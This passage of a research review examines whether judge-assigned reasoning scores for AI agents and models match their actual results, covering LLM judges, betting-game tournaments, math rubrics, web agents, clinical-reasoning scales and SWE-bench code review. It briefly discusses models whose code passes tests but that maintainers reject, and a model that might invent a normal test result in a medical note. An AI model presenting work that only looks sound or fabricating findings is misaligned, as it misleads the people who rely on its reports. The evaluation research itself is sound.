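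The tuned judge over-credited 6 runs and the other judge 9, a reduction of one third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half. The whole improvement comes from three runs. If the two rubrics were equally good, all three disagreements would favor the same rubric about a quarter of the time, so the test is too small to show which is better. Both judges also missed eight of the ten successes, and a judge that marked every run as a failure would have been right 83.9 percent of the time.

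On a second benchmark, in which agents shop online, over-crediting barely fell, from 23 to 22 of 47 failures. The tuned rubric ranked the runs somewhat better, but its scores were further from the true ones, with an average error of 0.34 compared with 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simpler approach, adding four labeled examples to the generic rubric, raised over-crediting in the customer-service test from 9 runs to 17.

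For customer service, the method also required 111 runs with known results and about 200 calls to the judge. All the experiments used a single small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and judge, and the same rubric might help a stronger judge either more or less.

Quinn and colleagues argue that passing a broken agent is worse than failing a good one, which usually just means a retry. This makes sense when the judge replaces an outcome check. But a rubric tuned this way would measure reasoning poorly. The tuning would build in outcome bias, because it treats every sound decision that failed through bad luck as one the judge should have marked down.

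Judges therefore let results influence their ratings of reasoning, and reasoning influence their ratings of results. Both errors make the two scores agree more than they should. Suppose an agent reasons soundly in half of its successful runs and half of its failed ones. If a judge marks the reasoning as sound in 60 percent of the successful runs and 40 percent of the failed ones, sound reasoning will appear to make success more likely when it doesn't.

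### From altered records to ordinary runs

Because these experiments change one thing and hold everything else constant, they can show that the change moved a verdict, but not how large the effect is in ordinary runs. Baron and Hershey's raters and Nakayashiki's models were given the relevant odds. A judge of an ordinary run usually has to estimate them, and people who know a result tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Nakayashiki reports that Almeida and colleagues found in 2024 that language models showed this hindsight effect much more strongly than people when judging legal responsibility. Hindsight can add to outcome bias, so the total distortion may be larger outside the laboratory.

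Planted flaws differ from natural ones because they don't change the later steps in the record. When an agent actually misreads a source, it may then run a useless search or report a wrong total, which gives the judge more chances to notice the mistake. It may also build a consistent report around the mistake, which makes it harder to find. In REFLECT, the later steps are unchanged, so a judge that gives the original and the flawed version the same score may have seen the flaw and considered it harmless.

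REFLECT also pairs every flawed record with its original, so it doesn't measure how common flaws are or how often a judge reports one that isn't there. The probability that a flagged run is flawed depends on both numbers. Suppose a judge flags half of the flawed runs and a tenth of the sound ones. If half of all runs are flawed, 83 percent of the flagged runs are flawed, but this falls to 21 percent if only 5 percent of all runs are flawed.

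## Studies that score reasoning and results on the same runs

Planting flaws in reasoning shows which ones a judge can notice, but not whether the reasoning it prefers leads to better results. To test that, researchers score both the reasoning and the result of ordinary runs and check whether the two scores are correlated. Games played for chips suit this purpose because the result can be counted without a judge.

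### Newly generated betting games

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates two-player betting games and had twelve language models play 50 of them against each other. The program combines cards, bets, auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to peek at the opponent's hand, so the games are very unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. In one game, each player starts with 10 chips, puts 3 into the pot and receives three cards from an eight-card deck. There are up to two rounds of betting, and between them a player can peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50 percent chance of having to pay a chip. The higher sum of card ranks wins, with 3 points subtracted for each king and 3 added for a pair of jacks.

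The result of a deal is the chip margin, which is one model's chip gain minus the other's. If a model wins 3 chips, its opponent loses 3 and the margin is 6. Because the result depends heavily on the cards, each pair of models played each deal twice, swapping seats the second time. If only the cards mattered, the same seat would win by 6 both times and each model's two margins would cancel.

Shadarevian and colleagues used 20,206 such pairs to estimate each model's strength in chips per game, relative to the average model. GPT-6 Astra ranked first at +0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B last at −2.56. The researchers also predicted the models' strengths in ten new games before any model had played them, and the predicted ranking closely matched the actual one, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

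They also measured what each game demands by simulating simple players, without using the language models' results. Three of the measures matter for the reasoning scores:

- information, or how much a simple player gains by planning around its own cards;
- temporal contingency, or how far the comparison between actions depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds;
- opponent dependence, or how far that comparison depends on who the opponent is.

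### Points for three kinds of reasoning

A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, read 9,778 moves, each with the game's rules and the information the player had at that point. It gave 0 to 3 points for each of three kinds of reasoning in the player's response.

| Points | Opponent modeling | Private information | Planning depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the opponent | Does not use its own hand as evidence | Considers only the current move |
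| 1 | Mentions the opponent but treats it as fixed | Names the hand, perhaps with a word on its strength | Mentions later turns without conditions |
| 2 | Predicts the opponent's likely action | Combines two private sources, or works out a win rate or expected value | Considers one fork in later play |
| 3 | Considers what the opponent expects of the player | Does both, with several sources and numbers | Considers two or more linked or parallel forks |

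The judge did not score whether the move was good or see how the deal ended, which limits outcome bias. But the points reflect how much reasoning of each kind the text contains, so a player that miscalculates its chance of winning can still get 3 points for reasoning about private information.

Shadarevian and colleagues then compared the points for each move with the chip margin of the deal it came from. For private information, the main part of their equation is

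margin = model's average + b₁r + b₂h + b₃(r × h),

where r is the rubric score, and h is 1 if the game is in the top third for information and 0 otherwise. The last coefficient, b₃, is called an interaction. It was 1.15, so an extra point for private information went with 1.15 more chips on the games where such information matters most than it did on other games. For planning depth and the top third for temporal contingency, the interaction was 0.93. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 0.4 to 1.9 chips and from about 0.3 to 1.6.

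Opponent modeling showed no such link. In a comparison of the top and bottom thirds for opponent dependence, the interaction was 0.08 chips (standard error 0.21). Four judges from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families then scored the same 869 responses. Under all four, higher scores for private information and planning went with higher margins on the matching games, but higher scores for opponent modeling did not.

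### What the interactions leave open

An interaction is the difference between two slopes and doesn't determine either one. Each point for private information is associated with b₁ more chips in most games and b₁ + 1.15 more in information-heavy games. If b₁ is zero, a point is associated with 1.15 more chips in information-heavy games and no difference in the rest. If b₁ is −0.50, a point is associated with 0.65 more chips in information-heavy games and 0.50 fewer in the rest. In that case, a benchmark that gave the same credit for private information in every game would reward something associated with fewer chips in most of them.

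The result is also an association, because nobody assigned the reasoning at random. Including each model's average in the equation rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that strong models both reason more and win more, but the cards dealt could still explain the association. As Shadarevian and colleagues point out, a model often reasons about its hand when the hand is decisive. A model with a very strong hand can easily calculate that it will probably win, and then it wins. Swapping seats cancels this luck in the ranking of models, but the analysis of reasoning uses the margin from a single deal.

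The size of the link is another reason to suspect that the cards contribute to it. The overall gap between GPT-5.4, ranked second, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ranked tenth, is 1.11 chips per game. One more rubric point on a single move is unlikely to be worth more than that by itself.

A separate experiment came closer to testing causation by having four model families play identical deals against the same opponents at low and high reasoning effort. High effort raised the margin in every family, by 0.06 to 0.53 chips, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically significant, and it came from just three games. Because the experiment varied how much the models reasoned and not how they reasoned, it can't confirm a link between any one column of the rubric and results.

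The links also depend on how the games are measured. With an earlier set of measures, the interactions were 0.69 for private information and 0.40 for planning, and neither was statistically significant. Shadarevian and colleagues had computed those measures in a cheaper screening of 2,000 candidate games, and defined them differently. A crude measure puts some games in the wrong third, which shrinks an interaction even when it is real. Suppose the true interaction is 1.15 chips and 17 of the 50 games are information-heavy. If the crude measure finds only 11 of them and fills the other six places with ordinary games, the measured interaction is

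1.15 × (11/17 − 6/33) ≈ 0.54.

Misclassification could therefore explain the weaker result, but so could chance, since a chance finding may appear under one set of measures and not another. A strict correction for testing three kinds of reasoning with two sets of measures multiplies each p-value by six. This raises the p-values from 0.002 to 0.012 for private information and from 0.007 to 0.042 for planning, so both results remain significant at the 0.05 level, though planning only narrowly. The planning result is also weaker for two other reasons. It falls to 0.71 chips (p = 0.046, before any correction) after an adjustment for the size of the game, and temporal contingency partly measures the effect of unseen cards, which planning can't reveal.

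Models hardly adapted their reasoning to the game. Scores for planning and for reasoning about private information did not rise on the games where those skills mattered most, and planning scores were slightly lower on larger games. A high average reasoning score therefore doesn't mean that an agent uses each kind of reasoning when it is needed.

### Why modeling the opponent did not pay

A model makes only about 2.4 moves per deal, has no memory of earlier deals and doesn't know which model it is playing, so it has very little evidence for predicting its opponent. Knowing the opponent might not have helped much. In simulations, Shadarevian and colleagues compared the best action against one particular opponent with the best action against the whole population of simple players. In every game, the two differed in value by at most 0.05 standard deviations of a deal's result.

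Those simple players followed random strategies, and opponents with a clearer plan are easier to exploit. In another test, language models wrote complete strategy programs for 20 of the games. Players who could read the opponent's program won 0.72 chips more per game than players who could not read it but faced the same program. Five games with an exactly known best response were scored on a scale where 0 is the worst possible play against the program and 1 is the best. GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 without the program and 1.02 with it (values above 1 reflect sampling error), while Llama scored 0.53 both times. Accurate information about an opponent therefore helps, at least for a capable player, but the rubric gives points for any prediction about the opponent, even a wrong one.

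Strong players may also need to predict their opponents less. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. When one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can expect at least the equilibrium payoff against any opponent. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against the solutions. The five frontier models broke even, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

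Opponent modeling could still help in repeated play, which the tournament did not test. Over many deals against the same opponent, a model could observe how often that opponent bluffs and adjust.

### A bluff that the opponent always called

Game 4968 uses only a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. If the other player bets, the holder of the queen has to decide whether that player has the winning king or is bluffing with the jack.

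GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 both derived the equilibrium in their written reasoning. The bettor always bets the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13. The jack and king are equally likely at the start, so the share of bets that are bluffs is

(9/13) / (1 + 9/13) = 9/22,

or about 41 percent. At that rate, the holder of the queen does equally well by calling and folding. It follows that, compared with folding, a call gains 13 units against a jack for every 9 it loses against a king. The value of calling therefore depends on how often the other player bluffs.

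| Bettor's habit | Share of bets that are bluffs | Average gain from calling instead of folding |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0% | −9 |
| Bluffs at the equilibrium rate | 41% | 0 |
| Always bluffs with the jack | 50% | +2 |

In the tournament, bettors almost always held the king. GPT-5.4 folded its queens, which was the right choice against players who never bluff. DeepSeek V3.1 treated a jack and a king as equally likely, calculated that calling had a positive value, and called every time. Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against Llama, which also called every time.

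Bluffing with a jack is as good as not bluffing against an opponent who follows the equilibrium. It is a mistake against Llama, but Astra could not have learned this from one deal. Astra led the overall ranking, but its strength on this game was −0.95. It still won chips on average, but fewer than expected from other models' results against the same opponents. The September models, including Astra, met only one to three opponents in each game, and the reordering in game 4968 is within sampling noise. The game therefore illustrates how the scores can diverge, but it is not evidence of how often they do.

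A composite score that includes points for opponent modeling would probably have rewarded Astra's losing bluff. Deriving the equilibrium involves considering what the player with the queen expects the bettor to do, which fits the rubric's description of 3 points. GPT-5.4, whose fold was profitable, would earn the same 3 points for the same derivation. DeepSeek's even odds would probably earn fewer. Suppose another agent ignores its opponent and earns no points, but declines to bluff with its jack and loses only 2 chips. If the composite counts each rubric point as more than 1.33 chips, Astra scores higher than that agent despite losing 6 chips.

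Whether the credit is deserved depends on the agent's future opponents. If they play close to equilibrium, bluffing loses nothing on average, and the loss to Llama is weak evidence about Astra's ability. If they call like Llama, the reasoning rests on a false assumption about them. Playing more deals would average out the luck of the cards but would not settle the question, because Llama would keep calling.

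An exact score for each decision can have the same limitation. Shadarevian and colleagues also calculated the regret of 66,306 tournament decisions. A decision's regret is the number of chips it gives up compared with the best action, assuming both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. Regret can be calculated without a judge and does not depend on who wins. Astra chose an action with zero regret 99.1 percent of the time. Bluffing with the jack in game 4968 also has zero regret by this definition, even against a player who never folds.

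### Rubrics written from right and wrong solutions

Reasoning scores and results agree more closely in mathematics, partly because of how the rubrics are made. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems, each with its own rubric listing steps a solution should contain, common mistakes and optional insights. To check their judge, they took 100 solutions from successive stages of training, covering 664 rubric items, and compared its marks with whether the final answer was correct.

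| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended steps completed | 74.2% | 24.7% | 0.62 |
| Listed mistakes made | 2.5% | 24.2% | −0.31 |
| Optional insights used | 12.5% | 0% | 0.28 |

Annotations by two of the researchers agreed with the judge on 89.3 percent of the rubric items, so the judge was applying the rubric much as a person would. But the rubric isn't an independent measure of reasoning. GPT-5 wrote the items after seeing the true answer and several solutions labeled right or wrong, so they tend to describe whatever separated the right solutions from the wrong ones. The judge also saw each solution's final answer.

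In both example rubrics that Xie and colleagues print, one recommended step contains the answer. For a problem whose answer is 10, the last step is to isolate the required expression and state that it equals 10. Rubrics have about 4.6 recommended steps on average. If one of them always contains the answer, that step alone could account for up to 22 of the 50 points that separate correct from incorrect solutions.

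The sample also mixes easy and hard problems, and models from early and late in training. Both scores will usually be higher for easy problems and for models late in training. The scores could therefore correlate even if the rubric didn't predict which of one model's attempts at a problem were right. Comparing those attempts with each other would be a better test of whether the rubric adds information.

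In a separate check without a rubric, Xie and colleagues had a judge mark each step of 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B as right or wrong. Their counts cover 997 of the solutions and form a joint table, a format that can show differences between agents with identical averages.

| | Every step marked right | At least one step marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 194 | 194 |
| Incorrect answer | 18 | 591 |

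Half of the correct answers, 194 in all, came from solutions with at least one step that the judge rejected, but they may not all have been lucky. The solutions with correct answers had about five steps each, and if the judge wrongly rejects one sound step in ten, 41 percent of flawless five-step solutions will have at least one rejected step. In other solutions, the mistake may have been real but harmless, or the model may have corrected it later. In the 18 solutions at the lower left, either the judge missed a mistake or the solution never stated a usable answer, so bad luck can't explain these failures.

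The judge rejected 18.2 percent of the individual steps in solutions with correct answers and accepted 49.9 percent of those in solutions with incorrect answers. The second figure overstates how much sound reasoning the failed solutions contain. The judge was told to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so a valid deduction from a false result counts as correct.

### Web agents that decide better than they explain

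Results and reasons diverged more clearly when agents had to investigate before deciding. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 115 cases from Wikipedia, a copy of a Reddit-style forum and the back office of an online shop. The first page often points to the wrong decision, and the decisive evidence is on other pages. For example, a refund request may look fraudulent until the agent opens the order history.

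DeepSeek-V3.2, acting as judge, scored each agent's explanation from 0 to 1 for identifying the problem, citing the decisive evidence and drawing a valid conclusion. The agent's decision scored 1 if it matched the correct one, 0.8 if it was an acceptable alternative, and 0 otherwise. For example, an agent that escalated a shop case it should have denied received 0.8 for its decision.

The decision score was higher than the reasoning score in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and site in the results table, although Sakib and colleagues report 22 in their text. A gap between the two averages is weak evidence of luck or guesswork, because the scores use different scales. An explanation with the right general idea and no specifics gets about half marks, while a decision picked from a short menu can get full marks. On the forum, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.7 percent for decisions and 28.0 percent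 for reasoning. Since these are not shares of runs, the difference doesn't mean that at least 42.7 percent of its runs combined a correct decision with unsound reasoning.

The pages that agents opened are better evidence. Wikipedia cases require three or four articles, and the first opens automatically. Agents covered about 30 percent of the required pages, so they rarely opened any beyond the first. Yet they scored 76.6 percent for decisions in cases designed to require a second article. They also scored 73.6 percent in cases where an automatic filter had flagged a good edit, so suspicion of every edit wouldn't explain their scores. They may have relied on the wording of the case or on facts they already knew, although the articles were deliberately obscure.

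One of the largest gaps was in forum cases where a picture contradicts a written claim. Agents scored 1.5 percent on reasoning and 64.2 percent on decisions in these cases. They worked from the text of the web pages, so they probably couldn't see the pictures. The low reasoning score matters because agents that decide without the evidence may do much worse when the surface clues change.

Agents also made wrong decisions while giving reasonable explanations. In Wikipedia cases where three accounts had coordinated their edits, agents scored 30.9 percent for reasoning and 10.2 percent for decisions. In the shop, some agents recognized the type of fraud but chose the wrong action from seven options.

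A model's reasoning score was a poor predictor of its decision score. Across the eight models, the correlation between the two scores was −0.36 on Wikipedia, −0.19 in the shop and 0.44 on the forum. With so few models, none of these correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero. The table shows how combining the two scores with equal weights affects the Wikipedia results for four of the models.

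| Model | Reasoning | Decision | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.4 | 62.3 | 46.9 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 36.6 | 61.7 | 49.2 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 42.9 | 54.9 | 48.9 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 41.1 | 54.9 | 48.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest decision score of the eight models but only the fourth-highest composite. Both rankings are uncertain because there were only 35 Wikipedia cases and both scores depend on the evaluators' choices. When Sakib and colleagues removed the credit for acceptable alternatives, the new decision ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.33. When GPT-5.1 replaced DeepSeek as the judge of reasoning, the old and new rankings correlated at 0.92 on the forum, 0.68 on Wikipedia and 0.62 in the shop, and these are the better of two attempts.

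Sakib and colleagues also gave agents hints about where to look, which tests whether better investigation leads to better decisions.

| Average change with hints, in points | Required pages opened | Reasoning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | +16.0 | +7.7 | +11.4 |
| Forum | +9.0 | +6.2 | +7.9 |
| Wikipedia | +3.2 | +4.6 | 0.0 |

On Wikipedia, hints improved reasoning scores but not decisions, and five of the eight models made worse decisions with them. The gains in pages opened and in reasoning are probably somewhat inflated, because the figures use the better of two kinds of hint for each model and site. The hints also contained keywords from the correct solutions, so in the shop and on the forum they may have improved decisions either by leading agents to the evidence or by giving away part of the answer.

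## Medical studies of reasoning scores and diagnostic accuracy

Medical educators were grading written reasoning before anyone tested AI on it. When a hospital admits a patient, a doctor writes a note that summarizes the case, lists the possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis) and argues for the most likely one. Supervisors read these notes partly to learn how trainees think. Baker and colleagues published IDEA, a scale for grading the notes, in 2015. Schaye, Miller and colleagues revised it in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* (2022) because the original didn't describe what each score meant.

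The revised scale, R-IDEA, runs from 0 to 10 and applies the same four items to every case. HealthBench's physicians instead wrote separate criteria for each conversation.

| Item | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and terms that classify the problem, such as "volume overload" |
| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | 1 for a vague or implied list or ranking, 2 for an explicit list with an explicit ranking |
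| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 0–2 | 1 for one objective finding, 2 for two or more |
| Explanation of alternatives | 0–2 | The same, for at least one alternative |

### A perfect score for a wrong diagnosis

None of the scale's four items covers whether the diagnosis is right. Schaye and colleagues didn't have the patients' full charts, so they rated whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. They expected supervisors who use the scale to judge both.

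An exam question in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) shows how far reasoning quality and diagnostic accuracy can differ. A 55-year-old man has had severe chest pain since that morning, two months after a heart attack. His heart makes a scratching sound, his electrocardiogram is abnormal across most of the heart, and a blood test shows no new heart damage. The correct answer is Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart that can follow a heart attack.

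A doctor could summarize all of this correctly but rank a second heart attack first, citing the electrocardiogram and the earlier attack, and Dressler syndrome second, citing the scratching sound and the blood test. That note would earn 10 out of 10 by the wording of the four items. A note that reads only "Dressler syndrome" would score close to zero, although the diagnosis is correct.

High marks on one item can also make up for low marks on another. Schaye and colleagues set 6 points as the cutoff for high quality, and 53 percent of 252 notes by trainees reached it. In *#KeyLIMEPodcast 355*, a review for medical educators, Snell asked whether a note could get zero for its summary and still pass. It can, if it gets 2 points on each of the other items. A note can also pass with 4 points for a full summary and 2 for a ranked list of diagnoses, without giving a reason for any of them.

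The summary carries 40 percent of the nominal weight, but most trainees did well on it, with an average of 3.37 out of 4. The published spreads and reliabilities imply that its effective weight is only about 15 percent. The average note lost 4.3 points, 3.6 of them for diagnoses that the writer hadn't ranked clearly or explained. A language model can easily earn those points if it is told to give a ranked list and a justification, whether or not it is better at finding the disease.

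### GPT-4 and physicians on the same cases

*Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (Cabral, Restrepo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 21 attending physicians and 18 residents, who are still in training. Each of the 20 simulated cases had four stages, from the patient's arrival to the test results. The medians below come from *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (2024), an account by BIDMC, the Boston hospital where Cabral works. The other figures come from MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test*.

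| | GPT-4 | Attending physicians | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median R-IDEA score | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Estimated probability of a high R-IDEA score | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Responses with incorrect reasoning | 13.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% |

GPT-4 scored highest on the R-IDEA reasoning scale, but its diagnostic accuracy, measured by how high the correct diagnosis ranked on each list, was similar to that of residents and attending physicians. Residents had the lowest R-IDEA scores but also the fewest responses with incorrect reasoning. GPT-4 made such errors significantly more often than residents but not more often than attending physicians, according to Solomon (2024), in *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning*.

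Length may explain part of this pattern. If each claim has a 3 percent chance of being wrong, a response with five claims has a 14 percent chance of containing an error. R-IDEA gives credit for citing more findings, so a higher-scoring response also has more chances to be wrong. But the residents' error rate probably reflects only two responses with errors, so it could be unusually low by chance.

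In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave the same cases to a newer model, OpenAI's o1-preview. They asked for a summary of the problem, a ranked differential diagnosis and a justification, which are what R-IDEA scores. The model earned a perfect score on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 47 perfect scores for GPT-4 and 28 for the attending physicians.

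Brodeur and colleagues also measured what share of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses (those dangerous to overlook) each response listed at the first stage of 18 of the cases. The median for o1-preview was 0.92, not significantly higher than for GPT-4, attending physicians or residents. Eighteen cases could easily be too few to reveal a real difference. The R-IDEA scores can't be used to tell whether there is one either, because they were nearly perfect and left almost no room for a better diagnostician to score higher.

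The stronger evidence that these models diagnose well comes from a separate experiment on 79 real emergency patients. Two physicians graded lists of diagnoses without knowing their source. Using only the information available when the patient arrived, OpenAI's o1 listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8 percent of cases, compared with 54.4 and 48.1 percent for two attending physicians. At admission to a ward, the figures were 79.7 percent for o1 and 75.9 and 68.4 percent for the attending physicians. Brodeur and colleagues didn't score these lists with R-IDEA, so the experiment can't show whether the two measures agree on the same patients.

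### A composite in which the diagnosis is worth a tenth

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, wanted a richer measure than whether a doctor named the right disease. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4 on up to six written cases. Both groups could use ordinary references such as medical databases. For each case, the physicians filled in a grid, and graders who didn't know which group they belonged to awarded points for:

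- each plausible diagnosis, up to three (1 point each);
- the findings for each diagnosis and the findings against it (up to 2 points each);
- the final diagnosis (2 points for the best answer, 1 for a plausible or insufficiently specific one);
- the next steps, such as further tests (up to 2 points for a correct response).

The final diagnosis is worth roughly a tenth of the total score, so an otherwise perfect response with the wrong final diagnosis would score about 90 percent. The graders gave no points for an incorrect diagnosis on the list but didn't penalize appropriate reasoning about it.

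The median composite score was 76 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92 percent, and its adjusted lead over the physicians without it was 16 points. That result comes from only three runs through six cases. The composite also gives little weight to the final diagnosis, so the lead doesn't establish that GPT-4 got more diagnoses right.

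Goh and colleagues also compared the two groups of physicians on the final diagnosis alone. The odds of a better diagnosis were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, and the odds of one that was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high, but neither difference was statistically significant. If physicians without GPT-4 were at least partly correct 60 percent of the time, an odds ratio of 1.9 would raise that to 74 percent, and the confidence interval of 0.9 to 4.0 would correspond to a range of 57 to 86 percent. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect on the composite score, but much weaker evidence about an effect on diagnosis.

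The final diagnosis was also the item that varied most. When Goh and colleagues removed it, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the items are with each other, rose from 0.64 to 0.67. This small rise is what one would expect if arguing well for and against several diseases is partly a different skill from picking the right one.

Later summaries tend to repeat the composite score. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) calls this the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning among the studies it reviews. Its abstract gives the composite scores of 76, 74 and 92 percent but omits the diagnosis-only result, so a reader could easily mistake them for rates of correct diagnosis.

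### A small pilot in rheumatology

In a smaller study, R-IDEA underestimated a difference. Kayacan Erdoğan and Babaoğlu (2024), in *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, gave ten cases to ten junior residents and two versions of GPT-4, one supplied with treatment guidelines and medical algorithms. Two specialists who didn't know who had written the answers also rated the handling of each case on a five-point scale.

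| Median score | GPT-4 with guidelines | Plain GPT-4 | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-IDEA (of 10) | 8.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Before diagnosis (of 5) | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| First treatment (of 5) | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Later treatment (of 5) | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Plain GPT-4's lead over the residents was not statistically significant on R-IDEA or on first treatment, but it was on the other two measures. The guidelines raised both R-IDEA scores and most of the ratings, as one would expect if both respond to medical knowledge. However, none of these measures counts correct diagnoses, and the analysis treated answers by the same person or model as independent, which overstates the precision of its results. Kayacan Erdoğan and Babaoğlu also defined a high R-IDEA score as 7 or more, while Schaye and colleagues used 6 or more, so the two studies' shares of high scores aren't comparable.

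### Newer models and the opposite gap

Two studies from 2026 compared reasoning scores with diagnoses across many models, and both found gaps between them. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* tested models that had to ask for the information they needed. It graded the full written reasoning of 17 models on an adapted R-IDEA scale. Across 1,008 evaluations, the average score was 8.22, and 91.1 percent reached the cutoff of 6, which only about half of the trainees' notes had met.

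Across 17 models, those with higher R-IDEA scores tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.56, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 8.90 on R-IDEA, but its accuracy was 56.4 percent, below the median. In a comparison of two conditions, most models' R-IDEA scores rose slightly while their written reasoning grew longer and they made fewer requests. A higher score can thus accompany less investigation, which matters when an agent must gather its own evidence. The study excluded the GPT-5 and Gemini models because they provide only summaries of their reasoning.

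Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, found that AI models were better at naming the final diagnosis than at producing a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 29 standardized cases, revealing the information in stages. Web search and extended reasoning were turned off, and medical students marked the answers against a reference manual. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80 percent of the time.

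The contrast with R-IDEA comes largely from the marking criteria. R-IDEA gives full marks for an explicit, ranked list, while the Mass General Brigham students compared the list's contents with a reference. A strict marking rule could also turn modest omissions into a high failure rate. If a list fails for missing any one of five required diagnoses, a model that includes each of them 70 percent of the time would fail 83 percent of the time. The models also wrote their differentials early, with little information, and named the final diagnosis once the data were complete. A poor early list may still do harm in a real hospital, where doctors use it to decide which tests to order.

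Script concordance tests also check the substance of the reasoning. Test-takers judge how much a new finding should change a doctor's confidence in a diagnosis. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), McCoy and colleagues found in 2025 that models optimized for reasoning scored much lower on these tests than on multiple-choice exams. The models chose the largest possible changes too often and "no change" too rarely.

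All of these studies appeared before GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may differ in size for the strongest current models. But a better model would not make R-IDEA more sensitive to wrong diagnoses, because none of its items covers them.

### Thinking, thorough writing and the next clinician

*A rubric landscape* describes R-IDEA as a measure of how well a clinician documents reasoning. The way researchers have automated it supports this description. One approach in *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* started by labeling diagnoses, patient data, words that rank the diagnoses, and words that link the data to the diagnoses. A program can find all of these in a note without determining whether the diagnosis fits the patient.

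Savage and colleagues tested whether writing in a clinician's style makes a model more accurate. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to diagnose patients in exam questions, either with ordinary step-by-step reasoning or by first forming a differential diagnosis. Forming a differential first lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. GPT-4 got 78 percent right with the differential and 76 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. An R-IDEA rater would presumably give more credit to the version with the differential for both models. Savage and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have reached its answer in some other way and then explained it in the requested format.

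The content of an explanation was a better indicator of whether the answer was right than its format was. Savage and colleagues reviewed 100 of GPT-4's explanations and found logic errors in 65 percent of those with wrong answers and 18 percent of those with right ones. If the model is right 78 percent of the time, about half of the answers with a logic error in their explanation would be wrong, compared with 11 percent of the rest. Raters who knew which answers were wrong may have looked harder for errors in those explanations, which would make the link between logic errors and wrong answers seem stronger than it is.

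Defenders of R-IDEA can reply that a good note is valuable whatever thinking lies behind it. American residents have to learn to communicate their clinical reasoning in the medical record, and a doctor who takes over at night needs to know what a colleague considered and why. In the Dressler example, the note has the wrong leading diagnosis but, unlike the bare diagnosis, it also records the scratching sound and the normal blood test, so the next doctor has what they need to correct it.

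This argument justifies scoring documentation in its own right, but only if the recorded findings are true. If a model invents a normal blood test result, the note can still score 10, and the next doctor is worse off than with no explanation. A rater needs the patient's chart to catch the error, which Schaye and colleagues' raters didn't have.

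## Expert review of code and mathematics that passed automatic checks

In coding and mathematics, a program can check part of an agent's work, such as whether software passes its tests or a final number is right. Experts sometimes reject work that passed these checks. The agent may have reasoned badly, or the checks may have covered too little of what a good result requires.

### Code that maintainers would not merge

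SWE-bench Verified, introduced in 2024, became a standard test of coding agents. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the agent receives a description of a problem and the project's code, but never sees the tests. It passes if its changes fix the tests for that problem, which fail on the original code, without breaking the tests that succeeded before.

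A code change that passes automatic checks still needs approval from the project's maintainers, the people responsible for the code. They review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the official version. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has found in experiments that high-scoring models often write changes that maintainers wouldn't accept, as Lu, Pan and colleagues note in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026).

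In METR's March 2026 experiment, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers could accept each change or request revisions, and METR did not tell them who or what had written it.

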